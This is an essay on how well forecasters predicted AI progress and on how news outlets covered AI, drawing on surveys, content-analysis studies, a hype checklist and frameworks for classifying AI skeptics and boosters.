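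Panelists came closer when they forecast only a few months ahead. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the eighth LEAP survey opened on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's year-end forecast.

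Forecasts about the use and effects of AI have been more accurate. Todd reports that most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and he agrees that none have appeared. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) describes the same divide among people known for predicting AI well, who did so largely by extending trends in technical progress and have a much worse record on politics and culture.

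Some groups on the panel have learned more from their mistakes than others. LEAP has twice asked the panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among those who answered both times, experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rating barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25, so its gap with the experts grew.

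### Forecasts that were too fast

People can also expect too much. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Todd judges that AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario described. By July 2026 they had raised the estimate to about 75%. They were grading their own work, and Todd had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so all three benefit if fast forecasts look accurate. Still,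 the main numbers are public, and by those numbers actual progress fell between the LEAP median and the boldest predictions.

A newspaper that contrasted a typical LEAP expert's views with an AI executive's would therefore have quoted two people who were wrong in opposite directions.

### How careful sources garbled the numbers

Even usually reliable sources can mislead reporters about expert opinion. In the highlights at the front of its public opinion chapter, Stanford HAI states that experts expect generative AI "to assist 80% of U.S. work hours by 2030", while the public expects 10%. The correct expert figure, given later in the chapter, is 18%. Anyone who read only the highlights would think the gap was 70 percentage points instead of eight.

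The institute made a subtler mistake with its own data. For LEAP, it had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid version, AI matches the best human minds, compresses years of research into days or weeks and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match. Their average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues misreported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

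The share of a panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario differs from the probability she gives that scenario. Suppose one expert is certain that 60% of the panel will choose moderate progress, 23% rapid and 17% slow. She answers 23% for rapid, although she sees no chance that most panelists will choose it. Another expert thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone chooses rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. He also answers 23%, because that is the average share he expects. Readers can't work out either expert's probabilities from these answers. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised both the report and the post after readers pointed out that it had confused shares with probabilities. Earlier copies still have the old wording.

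An accurate summary can also leave out an important caveat. In another LEAP survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting. Experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. The institute's blog post called superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the post left out a caveat in the full report. Many forecasters thought the test favoured AI because it had a fixed human baseline from 2024, allowed AI systems many attempts and used many questions about weather, sports and finance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to play down AI's success, but its article quotes the missing passage in full.

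AI has since improved quickly on this test too. According to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters. That is short of outperforming them, so the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 may still prove right.

### Optimism and accuracy

The most widely quoted gap between experts and the public concerns hopes, not forecasts of ability. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, people who had written for or presented at AI conferences. It asked whether AI would have a positive effect on various parts of life over the next 20 years. Stanford HAI gives these results:

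| Positive effect expected on | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

Nobody can yet check how accurate these answers are, and some of the disagreement is about values. Two people can agree that AI will replace many office workers but disagree about whether that is good. Because the experts work in the field, they may also picture the benefits more easily than the layoffs.

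People can have low hopes for AI and still expect it to be powerful. In the same Pew survey, 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of experts. Many Americans seem to expect AI to be weaker but more harmful than experts predict. Superforecasters, by contrast, tended to expect slightly less progress than experts in the first three LEAP surveys, but in the eighth survey 70% of them predicted that AI would be good for the United States over 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

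A news story that calls the public "wrong about AI" for being less optimistic therefore treats a preference as a mistake. The FrontierMath forecasts, including those by experts, were mistakes.

### Which AI questions have two sides

Coverage of measured abilities, such as writing computer-checked proofs, needs the least balance. If a model solves 94% of a fixed set of problems, a reporter can state that result without polling experts. Critics can still dispute what a result means, as in the comment about the 15 programming problems, and including such criticism improves the story.

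There is real disagreement about how fast AI will progress. In the eighth LEAP survey, the institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms at least 90% of professionals on nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Because these dates assume AGI arrives this century, it would be wrong to report that experts think it more likely than not by 2050. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives about 40%.

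The headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports an expert view that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. AI researchers' median forecast for AGI has also moved earlier, from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That review does not settle whether researchers were responding to evidence or continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. A reporter can fairly quote someone who says 2027 and someone who says 2065, but should add the median, the spread and the date of the survey. It would also help to say that AI's abilities have recently advanced faster than typical forecasts predicted.

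People disagree even more about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave much higher probabilities of human extinction from AI than superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other. Participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so a good track record doesn't help to choose between those views.

Estimates of extinction risk may be unstable. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of events such as being struck by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million. Changing the format changed the median by a factor of 750,000, so a single figure for what "people" or "experts" think about extinction deserves suspicion.

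In December 2024, Hashim argued that journalists who dismissed AGI as marketing were repeating the mistake of climate coverage. That argument fits some of these questions better than others. Balanced climate stories hid a broad and correct agreement among scientists, but there was no such agreement that AGI was near. In a survey from the same month, which Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize. A reporter who followed Dunwoody's advice and stated what most experts thought would have told readers that such a result was probably three decades away, when it took less than two years.

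People who expected rapid progress were therefore more like Marshall and Warren, whose minority theory about ulcers turned out to be right, than like the climate scientists. Hashim's advice to take AGI seriously has held up, since AI has beaten most forecasts of its abilities. But his comparison doesn't justify treating an early date for AGI, or a high risk of catastrophe, as settled science. It works much better for abilities that people have already measured or checked, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis.

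## Who is quoted in AI news, and in what tone

AI has exceeded most forecasts of its abilities, yet critics usually complain that AI news makes the technology sound too impressive. Researchers have tested this complaint with content analyses, much as the Boykoffs did for climate coverage. Studies of coverage up to about 2021 mostly found that companies set the agenda and reporters seldom challenged them. Several newer studies found a more cautious press, at least in leading American newspapers. These findings are compatible, because a newspaper can quote executives constantly and still focus on what goes wrong. None of the studies checked whether the news described AI's abilities accurately.

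### Companies as the main source

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, including running shoes, sex robots and brain preservation. People from industry made up a third of the sources, almost twice the share from universities. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. Reporters often presented AI as a solution to problems from cancer to coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether something else might work better.

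Canadian coverage looked similar, though the experts quoted most often were different. Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues (2023), in *Entraîner l’actualité*, used software to sort 7,244 articles from five Canadian publications between 2012 and 2021, and interviewed 14 journalists. About 2,500 articles were mainly about business, the economy and funding, and another 2,000 about possible uses of AI. Nearly 45% of the French-language articles ran in the business pages. One journalist estimated that the press presented new technologies in a "wow" way 90% of the time.

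The experts quoted most often in Canadian coverage were computer scientists working on AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No researcher known for criticising AI appeared more than 40 times in ten years. Dandurand and colleagues also found that newspapers paid little attention to the more than $1.5 billion the government spent on AI, or to the close ties between universities, companies and officials. However, frequently quoted AI researchers aren't necessarily enthusiasts. Hinton and Bengio both later became famous for warning that AI could be catastrophic.

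*From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism* (Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 7,000 Chilean newspaper articles from 2008 to 2023, using software to find common topics and searching for words linked to criticism of AI. Industry and technology dominated the coverage, American technology companies were highly visible, and critical issues were rare but became more common. Before December 2019, the database held only one of the four newspapers, the conservative El Mercurio, so any trend over the whole period partly reflects a change in which papers it covered.

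In 2024 Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who had worked on the British study, summarized this research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He cited a review of 30 studies that mostly found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", and concluded that AI coverage tended to follow industry sources and often took their claims at face value, though technologists had complained to him in private of relentlessly negative stories about killer robots. Nielsen acknowledged that most of the studies predated the surge of interest in generative AI, so his conclusion is better evidence about the 2010s than about the present.

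These studies show who was quoted, but not whether those people were wrong. The head of Google DeepMind had a commercial interest in predicting that AI would soon solve a Millennium problem, but was closer to the truth than the doubters. A researcher who counted that forecast as a sign of hype would have mistaken the more accurate view for the exaggerated one.

### Newer studies find more caution

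For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students coded 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. They recorded whether each article gave more weight to AI's benefits or to its drawbacks, including technical failings, and whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI system under discussion. University researchers who had built a system counted as having a stake, even if they didn't work for a company.

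| Articles | Number | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208 | 46% | 37% |
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| Quoted only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Quoted people with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Quoted nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The overall lead for benefits comes from the Wall Street Journal, which supplied almost half of the articles. If each newspaper counted equally, about 42% of coverage would emphasise benefits and 40% costs.

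Few articles used the language of hype, such as comparing AI to electricity or fire. When they did, the hype often came in one or two sentences from someone with a stake in the product. Articles about AI falling short of earlier promises were more common. A New York Times story on IBM's Watson, for example, called the system a "sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype and hubris". Over half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, while only five mentioned fears of mass unemployment.

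These striking differences between sources don't prove that quoting an outsider makes a story more critical. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company that made it, while one investigating a wrongful arrest will call the victim's lawyer, and the company may decline to comment. The subject could therefore determine both the sources and the tone. Reporters could also be critical without quoting an outsider. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in the New York Times emphasised costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal. Vicsek and colleagues found that the journalists in these articles voiced their own negative opinions.

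According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the arrival of ChatGPT. Journalists at all three papers were fascinated by systems like ChatGPT, but they also described conflicts between governments, companies, experts and citizens, and compared AI to nuclear weapons. Magalhães and Smit call the dominant attitude "open-ended technological inevitability", the view that AI will change everything but nobody knows how.

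Magalhães doesn't think this excuses the journalists. He argues that treating AI as inevitable served the big technology companies, and that reporters should have given more space to people calling for radical resistance. His argument is partly a political judgement. A reporter could fairly describe what AI can do without quoting anyone who wants to stop it, though a story about whether schools should adopt AI would be worse without them.

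### Caution as a regional habit

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared AI news from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The study collected 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024, of which 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000 turned up in the same search but were about something else, and served as a comparison.

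Piper and Pearman had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, state the moral of each story in a sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. They counted words such as "risk", "ethics" and "privacy" as caution, and words such as "progress" and "efficiency" as innovation. The models also classified each story as positive, neutral or negative. People who checked a sample judged 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's to be at least moderately relevant, but the two models' rankings of the most common keywords agreed only loosely.

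North American stories about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. They were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. But North American articles in the comparison group were even more likely to be negative, at 41%, compared with 15% to 25% elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for whether each AI story was positive or negative, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15 points to five. They concluded that North American caution about AI largely reflects a general habit of negative reporting.

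The regional gap is convincing, but this explanation for it is less so. Both versions of the tone question in the paper's appendix are about how the story represents AI, not how gloomy the story is. If the models answered the same question about the comparison articles, the 41% describes passing remarks about AI, not the general mood of North American news. Adjusting for how stories portray AI was also bound to shrink the gap, whatever caused it, because a story that portrays AI badly will usually have a cautionary moral.

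Coverage from the other regions isn't a neutral standard either. The Chinese Communist Party owns China Daily, one of the two Chinese sources, and a government that wants to lead in AI has reasons to encourage stories about progress. So the comparison can't show whether the North American press is too negative or the Chinese press too positive.

### Why the studies disagree

Publication dates explain some of the disagreement. Research that Vicsek and colleagues cite found that English-language coverage grew more critical after 2010, although it still favoured benefits until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Since then, some studies have found more emphasis on risk, while one preprint found that positive coverage still dominated. Dates can't explain all of the disagreement, because the Chilean study ran until 2023 and found little criticism, and Piper and Pearman found large differences between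 regions in the same years.

The choice of newspapers matters at least as much. In the year Vicsek's team studied, the Wall Street Journal ran about twice as many mainly positive articles as mainly negative ones, while in the Washington Post negative articles outnumbered positive ones by 24 to 14. Separate studies of the two papers would have supported opposite conclusions about "the media". The British study also found that right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination and privacy.

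Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. The older studies asked mainly who appeared in the news and what it was about, while the newer ones asked about tone. By the older measure, the American newspapers were also close to industry, because 155 of the 208 articles, or 75%, quoted someone from a company. The British figure of 33% is a share of all sources, not of articles, so the two figures don't show that the American newspapers relied on companies more. If every article quoted one executive and two professors, industry would supply a third of the sources but appear in all of the articles. The Oxford Internet Institute confused sources with articles in its press release, which reported that a third of the articles were based on industry sources.

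Definitions of hype differ as well. Vicsek and colleagues counted only extremely positive expectations as hype, and called a period a hype phase only if coverage was increasing. Coverage dipped during the year they studied, so that year could hardly have qualified, however positive the articles were. Someone who also counts exaggerated fears as hype would find more of it in the same newspapers, though not much more in 2021 and 2022, when few articles mentioned a threat to humanity.

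### A critical story can still exaggerate

Tone is a poor guide to how capable an article makes AI seem. A negative article may warn that AI will soon escape human control, which makes AI seem very powerful, or report that a chatbot invents court cases, which makes it seem weak. Positive stories vary just as much. Some of the articles that Vicsek's team read welcomed AI's slow progress because it would preserve people's jobs.

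*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to identify the harms described in 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and sort them into seven categories. The category for safety, failures and limitations appeared in 20% of the American articles. In left-leaning American outlets, these stories tended to describe weaknesses, such as ChatGPT's "crude guardrails that can be easily broken". In right-leaning ones, they were more often about AI becoming powerful enough to annihilate humanity. The category combines both kinds of story, although they give readers nearly opposite ideas of what AI can do.

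The two sides also described other risks differently. Right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that discriminated against conservatives or portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that treated applicants of colour unfairly and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a faulty face match. Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they found, partly because of paywalls, so their results represent free news better than newspapers like those Vicsek's team studied.

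Readers may separate danger from ability too, as they seemed to do in Hou and colleagues' experiment with articles about catastrophe.

Press coverage of AI in 2021 and 2022 that avoided hype could still leave readers badly unprepared for what followed. The New York Times was right to call that period's AI systems "clunky and erratic at times", and Watson had failed to live up to IBM's promises. People could check these claims about the present, but some articles also advised readers to expect gradual evolution instead of rapid change, and the few that mentioned artificial general intelligence tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic. ChatGPT appeared five months after the sample ended, and within about four years AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Many experts had also expected slower progress.

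### A checklist against hype

In 2022 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, based on more than 50 articles from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. They looked for recurring mistakes but did not measure how common each one was. One example is a 2019 CNN story headlined "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". The review it reported on had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices, and an expert quoted at the end of the story considered this the real message.

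The checklist gives mixed results for Euronews' recent story on the Riemann proof, which ran under the headline "AI just cracked the biggest maths problem" and a subheading about the possible beginning of "advanced super intelligence".

Pitfall 7 is making unjustified claims about future progress, and the subheading is a good example. The proof shows what Claude could do in mathematics in November 2026, but it isn't enough evidence to predict superintelligence.

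Pitfall 5 in the checklist is hyperbole, defined as calling AI revolutionary or groundbreaking "without concrete evidence of their performance". The headline makes a very strong claim, but it passes because Lean had checked the proof. A reporter who toned the headline down just because it sounded like hype would have made the story less accurate.

Pitfall 1 is attributing agency to AI by describing it as acting without human supervision. The headline leaves out Levent Alpöge, who produced the proof with Claude, and a fuller version would have named both. But the item is outdated as a general rule. Claude had already written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem largely on its own, and a reporter who hid that would mislead readers. The checklist's statement that AI tools "only work in a narrow range of settings" is also outdated, though it was easier to defend in 2022.

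Almost all of the 18 items guard against overstating what AI can do, and hardly any guard against understating it. Forshaw's article, which still described the Riemann proof as a "claim" thirteen days after its certification, would pass most of the items. The advice about sources and evidence remains useful if reporters apply it in both directions, for example by asking for the test conditions behind an impressive score and checking the date of the research behind a claim that AI can't do something.

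### Speed, specialists and access

Reporters often have little time to make such checks. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the journalism professor Marisa Porto says newsrooms rush from one announcement to the next because even a story that is a day late loses value. She argues that they lack follow-up reporting on whether a product worked and whether anyone used it. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of Bakpax, an educational product that the New York Times covered in December 2019 in a 1,500-word feature relying almost entirely on company spokespeople. Bakpax shut down in May 2022.

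Speed also encourages reporters to write the same story. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, told Straight Arrow that journalists swarm around whatever fills their social media feeds. He defended some of this attention, because reporters have to ask AI executives about it when they say their products will put most people out of work. He also thinks journalists should concentrate on what AI can do now. This would avoid many bad predictions, but the coverage of 2021 and 2022 suggests that readers also need to know how quickly AI's capabilities are changing.

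Few newsrooms have staff who can judge a technical claim, such as whether a test score means anything. J. Scott Brennen, who led the British study, noted in 2018 that news organisations had been cutting specialist reporters, including those who covered science and technology. In Canada, Dandurand and colleagues found that business desks produced much of the coverage but were often poorly equipped to investigate AI's effects on society. Early articles also had too little space to explain how deep learning worked, though it is the method behind most current AI.

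Which news desk covers a story may affect whom reporters call. *AI hype in journalism*, Dodds's editorial for a journal's special issue, describes how reporters covering automation used to quote officials and administrators but turned to technology executives once the subject became "AI".

Even a specialist may depend on an AI company for access. Claude's progress on the zeta function in August 2026 came from an unreleased version, so reporters couldn't try the model on another problem. Anthropic decided what to publish and which staff could speak. Outside mathematicians could examine the argument, but they knew how many attempts had failed only because Anthropic disclosed it. Reporters who need interviews and early access have a reason to stay on good terms with a company, even without financial ties between AI companies and publishers. None of these studies measured whether companies withhold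 access to punish critical reporters, or whether reporters soften their stories to keep it.

Reporters can avoid some of this dependence by using results that others can check. The Lean files for the Riemann proof were public, as are many scores from organisations that test AI. A newspaper without a mathematician on staff could still have called someone who had compiled the code.

### What nobody has counted

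The most important gap is that none of these content analyses measured accuracy by comparing an article's claims about AI's abilities with the test results available when it was published. The studies also end in 2024 or earlier, so they miss the solved Millennium problems and the extinction warnings of September 2026. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether current news overstates AI's abilities more often than it understates them.

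A study could start by collecting every statement about what AI can or can't currently do from a sample of articles. For each one, coders would find the best relevant result available on the publication date and record whether the statement was accurate, overstated AI's abilities or understated them. They would need to treat forecasts separately, because only later events can settle those. They should also record whether the reporter endorsed a quoted claim, challenged it or just repeated it. Brüggemann and Engesser's work on climate news showed that counting quotations without recording this can be misleading.

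Whether an article understates AI capabilities depends on when it was published. An article stating that AI failed most FrontierMath problems would have been right in December 2025 and badly wrong nine months later. A coder rating articles against only the latest score would wrongly mark the December article as an understatement.

Researchers should report the size of the errors as well as their average direction. Suppose AI can solve 60% of the problems in a test, but five articles imply that it solves 80% and five imply 40%. The average error is zero, so the coverage looks balanced, but every article is wrong by 20 percentage points. Readers who see only one of them will be misled.

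Such a study would be harder to run than the climate ones. The Boykoffs could compare 14 years of articles with a scientific finding that only grew firmer, but researchers classifying AI news would need to update their standard of comparison every few months. They would also have to decide how to treat claims that no test can settle, such as that a model "understands" what it reads. Mathematics and programming would be the easiest subjects to start with, because organisations such as Epoch AI and METR publish dated results. The findings might not apply to medicine or teaching, where test scores are a weaker guide to how well AI works in practice.

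## How sorting commentators into skeptics and boosters misleads

Journalists often call people skeptics if they think companies overstate AI's abilities, and boosters if they promote those abilities. The labels mislead because they suggest a single scale from doubt to enthusiasm, when people disagree about several questions at once. You can infer little about someone's position on one question from their position on another.

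Suppose a newspaper wants to label three people as skeptics or boosters. An investor thinks that AI is extremely capable but that shares in AI companies cost far too much. A lawyer thinks that face-matching software works badly, and is suing the police for arresting her client after a false match. A safety researcher thinks that AI will soon be powerful enough to kill everyone. The newspaper would probably call both the investor and the lawyer skeptics, although they disagree about whether AI works. The researcher agrees with the companies about AI's power and with the lawyer that it is dangerous, so neither label fits. Even four yes-or-no questions about AI's present ability, progress, price and dangers would allow 16 combinations of answers.

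### Newton's two camps

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He associated the view that AI "is fake and sucks" with outsiders who write newsletters and post on social networks, and the view that it is "real and dangerous" with people who build or study the technology. Newton put himself in the second camp. He pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, companies' huge investments, and uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. He wrote that the first camp was "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while developers raised the ceiling.

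Newton summarised the first camp's case as a series of claims. Large language models can't become superintelligent, because they make predictions without understanding concepts. Making them bigger brings smaller and smaller gains. These limits are permanent, so investors will probably never get their money back. Each of these claims could be true without the others. Companies can lose money on a technology that works, as many railway companies did in the nineteenth century, and progress can continue by another method after making models bigger stops helping.

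Casey Newton's main example of an AI skeptic was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, who didn't recognise himself in the description. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus wrote that AI was obviously real, and that language models were overrated but already dangerous. He expected AGI to come eventually, though not soon, and wanted governments to start preparing for it at once. He called the choice between "fake" and "dangerous" a false dichotomy, since people can use a model that is blind to facts to produce propaganda. Newton had conceded in his essay that the view he was criticising wasn't quite Marcus's, but argued that people who did hold it found Marcus's arguments useful.

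Karpf's *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* explained how a weak technology can do harm. ShotSpotter sells police a network of sensors meant to locate gunfire. In 2012 the New York Times covered the debate over privacy, a worry that makes most sense if the system works. In 2024 the newspaper reported an audit that found the system wasted police officers' time. By Karpf's account, its errors never became rare enough for police to rely on it, but cities had already spent millions and officers had acted on false alarms. Once a government has bought a product, its failure harms the public as well as investors.

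Others objected to the division into two camps. Stiefel, in *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, thought that many of the people Newton was attacking held both of the positions he described. Riley, in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, sorted skeptics into nine groups, including cognitive scientists, teachers, artists and programmers who enjoy finding a model's mistakes. For almost every group, he asked whether its members believed that AI was fake or that it sucked. He answered "kind of" for one group, mostly journalists hostile to Silicon Valley, and no for the rest.

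Riley, a skeptic himself and a friend of Marcus, was describing people he knew, not reporting a survey. Some people do belong to Newton's first camp. In a passage quoted in *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, the journalist Kelsey Piper says that Zitron, a prominent critic of the industry, doubts that AI has uses, that the uses have economic value, that the revenue figures are real, and that companies will build the planned data centres. She argues that someone with so many doubts can no longer tell the plausible ones from the rest. A single label is fair for such a person, but it is a mistake to assume that everyone who shares one of these doubts shares them all.

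That assumption has become more harmful as evidence has come in. In his reply to Newton, Marcus listed mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses that language models had not come close to overcoming. Less than two years later, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so Newton was closer to right about mathematics. Marcus deserves some credit for telling Newton that generative AI might improve if developers added something besides more data and computing power. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The proof has no bearing on Marcus's warning that unreliable models can be dangerous. Readers who think of "the skeptics" as one camp may dismiss that warning because the camp was wrong about mathematics, or keep doubting the mathematics because the warning was sound.

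The word "AI" causes a similar problem. Marcus complained that Newton's list of achievements mixed chatbots with specialised systems that may work quite differently. Bender (2026) goes further in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that grouping them together is part of the marketing. Someone can reasonably trust a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and distrust one that claims to spot criminals from their faces, so it makes little sense to ask whether that person believes in AI.

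### Charts with more axes

Morris (2026), in *VET*, separates attitudes to AI into three dimensions. Valence is whether someone sees AI as good or bad, effectiveness is how well they think it works, and trajectory is how fast they expect it to advance, spread and affect society. Morris uses these dimensions to describe four common narratives in the American media.

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
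|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

Doom has no obvious place on a scale from skeptic to booster, because it differs from Hype only on whether the result will be good.

The framework is a clear improvement, although Morris sometimes uses it to build new camps. The paper suggests that people in the Denial group contradict themselves when they call AI ineffective and also fear its rapid adoption. Karpf's ShotSpotter example shows that both can be true, since buyers can rush to adopt something that doesn't work. Morris also places Marcus in the Denial group, although Marcus had written in 2024 that these tools were "already powerful". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the checklist against hype, appear in two of the four groups. Morris cites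 their 2024 book on AI "snake oil" as an example of Denial and their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, as the model of Normalcy.

Other critics have attacked the same essay from opposite directions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that it leaves people unprepared for how different AI may be. Watters (2026) rejects the idea from the other side in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for an education series that encourages critical views of AI. On a single scale, a position criticized from both ends would look moderate.

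In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation and slow-moving organisations, that limit its effects. The three place themselves high on both axes. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and institutions change will set the pace of everything else. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they want to know how to make the trials faster.

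Their chart puts many AI executives in the same corner as some of the industry's fiercest critics. Both groups expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, and they disagree over whether to speed up its development or slow it down. A reporter who quotes one of each would appear to cover the whole debate, but readers would not hear from anyone who questions whether a superintelligent system could transform hospitals and courts so easily.

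The chart also has no axis for how dangerous people think AI is, so someone who fears AI and someone who doesn't can occupy the same point. Kapoor and colleagues drew it to announce a new research organisation, which will work in the corner of the chart they found neglected. Instead of placing sources on a chart, a reporter may do better to ask each one the separate questions and print the answers.

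| | How able is AI? | What comes next? | Is it dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton in Platformer, 2024 | More capable than many critics admit | It will transform human life, perhaps radically | Yes |
| Marcus, 2024 | Useful, but language models are overrated | AGI will come, but not soon | Yes, already |
| Karpf, 2024 | Better than earlier models, but worse than advertised | Companies will probably break their grandest promises | Yes, because people will rely on faulty products |
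| Kapoor and colleagues, 2026 | Good at tasks with checkable answers, much less so at open-ended ones | Abilities will improve quickly and society will change more slowly | Yes, and society needs to become more resilient |

All four think that AI is dangerous, which the label "skeptic" would never suggest.

### Proofs and coffee mugs

Each camp can also keep finding good evidence for its view, because AI's abilities are uneven. A person who can prove a famous theorem can count the mugs on a table, so people assume that a machine's abilities also go together. They then generalise from whichever example they saw last, whether a proof or a blunder.

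*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured AI models' blunders on questions that people find easy. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, wrote 544 of these questions and tested 18 models on them. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions, so that the team could check whether a model that solved one version also solved the others.

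The exam's main scores differ in how many successes they require. One, the ceiling, counts a success if the model gets the answer at least once in several tries. The other, the floor, counts a success only if the model is right every time. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. In four tries,

chance of at least one correct answer = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴

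chance of four correct answers = *p*⁴.

If *p* is 80%, the first figure is 99.8% and the second is 41%. A company could advertise the first and a critic could publicise the second, and both would describe the same model accurately. If *p* is 97%, the first figure is almost 100% and the second is 89%.

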